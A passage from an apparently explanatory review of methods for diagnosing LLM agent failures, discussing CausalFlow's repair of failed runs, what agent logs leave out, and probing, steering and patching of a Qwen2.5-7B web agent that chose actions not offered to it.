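| Short programs (MBPP) | 41.2% | It ran the program's tests |
| Hard web-search questions (SealQA) | 21.9% | A language model predicted it |
| Medical web searches (MedBrowseComp) | 44.5% | A language model predicted it |

The main experiments cost about $85, or 15 cents per repair, including the original runs. Repairs to the hard search questions cost about 51 cents each because few attempts worked. But outside the programming task, most of the "reruns" were predictions by a language model, so they share some weaknesses with judging from a log. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each web-search task by hand and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could judge.

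Accepting a single success in three attempts also makes the test lenient. If repairing the summary works 10% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 27% of the time. Whether the summary counts as responsible in a given test would then depend on luck.

A more basic problem is that a repair can add information the agent never had. The model that suggested corrections received the right answer and an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the success rate of individual corrections fell from 63% to 41% on the hard search questions and from 65% to 59% on the medical ones, but rose by six points on programs. Some of the successful search repairs may therefore have worked because the answer leaked into them, although the answer could also legitimately help the model identify what had gone wrong.

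The same thing could happen at the plant. "The maintenance log records that a valve was fitted backwards" is a fair repair of the summary, because the summarising call could have written it from the forty pages. "The backwards valve caused the failure" supplies the conclusion that the diagnosing call was supposed to reach. If the chain succeeded with this second repair, we would learn little about whether the original omission caused the wrong diagnosis.

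Repairing failed runs doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. CausalFlow requires the agent to record its steps in a fixed format, which lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs only brought it back to 88.1%. On programs, asking a model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow, but with larger edits. CausalFlow's advantage there is that it shows which step to change.

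### What the log leaves out

A log contains what the agents wrote and what their tools returned, but not what else the agents might have written, so we can't tell from the log alone whether the summarising call omits the valve from 30% of its summaries or from all of them. The two cases need different fixes.

It also omits most of the computation behind each step. A model can get from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single pass and write only "Austin". Even when an agent writes out its reasoning, it may have settled on the answer beforehand, as Batra and colleagues often found in debates.

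This problem may be growing, given Lindsey's report that Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more without written reasoning. If models need to write less, even a complete log can lack the reason a step went wrong. Rerunning the step would show that it mattered, but researchers would have to look at the hidden states to find out what happened during the step.

### A web agent that invented buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures of a web agent running Qwen2.5-7B. At every step, the agent received a list of possible actions on the current page and had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, for example, the agent tried to type into a search box that didn't exist instead of clicking the "Shop" link.

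Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these invented actions. At the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen invented action above a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. They conclude that the model is already committed to the invented action by then.

The probe may instead have recognised pages on which the agent was likely to fail, such as those without a search box. Later, when the agent was about to name the page element, probes worked well even in the model's first layer. That layer has done little processing, so some of the signal probably came from what the agent had just written. To find out how much the hidden states add, we would need to compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text.

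The researchers got a more impressive result from steering, in which they used the probe's direction from layer 17 to shift the hidden state at the point where the agent starts to name the element. This corrected as many as 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. The direction clearly influences the choice, but steering lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a standard data format, to a numbered list.

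The attempts to find a circuit were much less successful. Strengthening the attention heads in layer 22 and halving the contribution of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24 fixed only 8.9% of invented actions, the best result from many combinations. Disturbing single components made the agent invent elements, but these were often nonsense strings, unlike the plausible "Search" boxes it normally invented. An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't help either, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

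Patching showed that the list of actions mattered. Corrupting the list lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 when the researchers corrupted the task description instead. Restoring the hidden state helped most at the last layer, which isn't very informative because the output comes directly from that layer. The experiment also couldn't show what about the list led the agent to choose one action over another.

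The agent's source of information also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could copy it from its own history, so corrupting the list made no difference. An explanation based only on the list would be wrong for those steps.

Patching works best with two runs that differ in one controlled way, and a web agent rarely produces such a pair. The researchers tried to create pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent invented an action only 38% of the time. After one different action, the agent was also on a different path, so the runs could no longer be compared step by step. Reruns of whole chains diverge too, but their success rates can be compared over many runs. Patching can't use this solution because it has to match individual hidden states.

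The internal evidence added an early warning to what the log showed, and a way to prevent many of the errors. A simple program could detect the errors without it, by checking whether each action is on the list before the agent carries it out. The easiest explanation to understand is that the agent followed a general plan, such as searching, that didn't suit the page. The logit lens supported this, since the hidden states favoured words like "Search" and "Find", but so did the invented actions in the log. Neither source explains why the model stuck to that plan when the list offered no search box.
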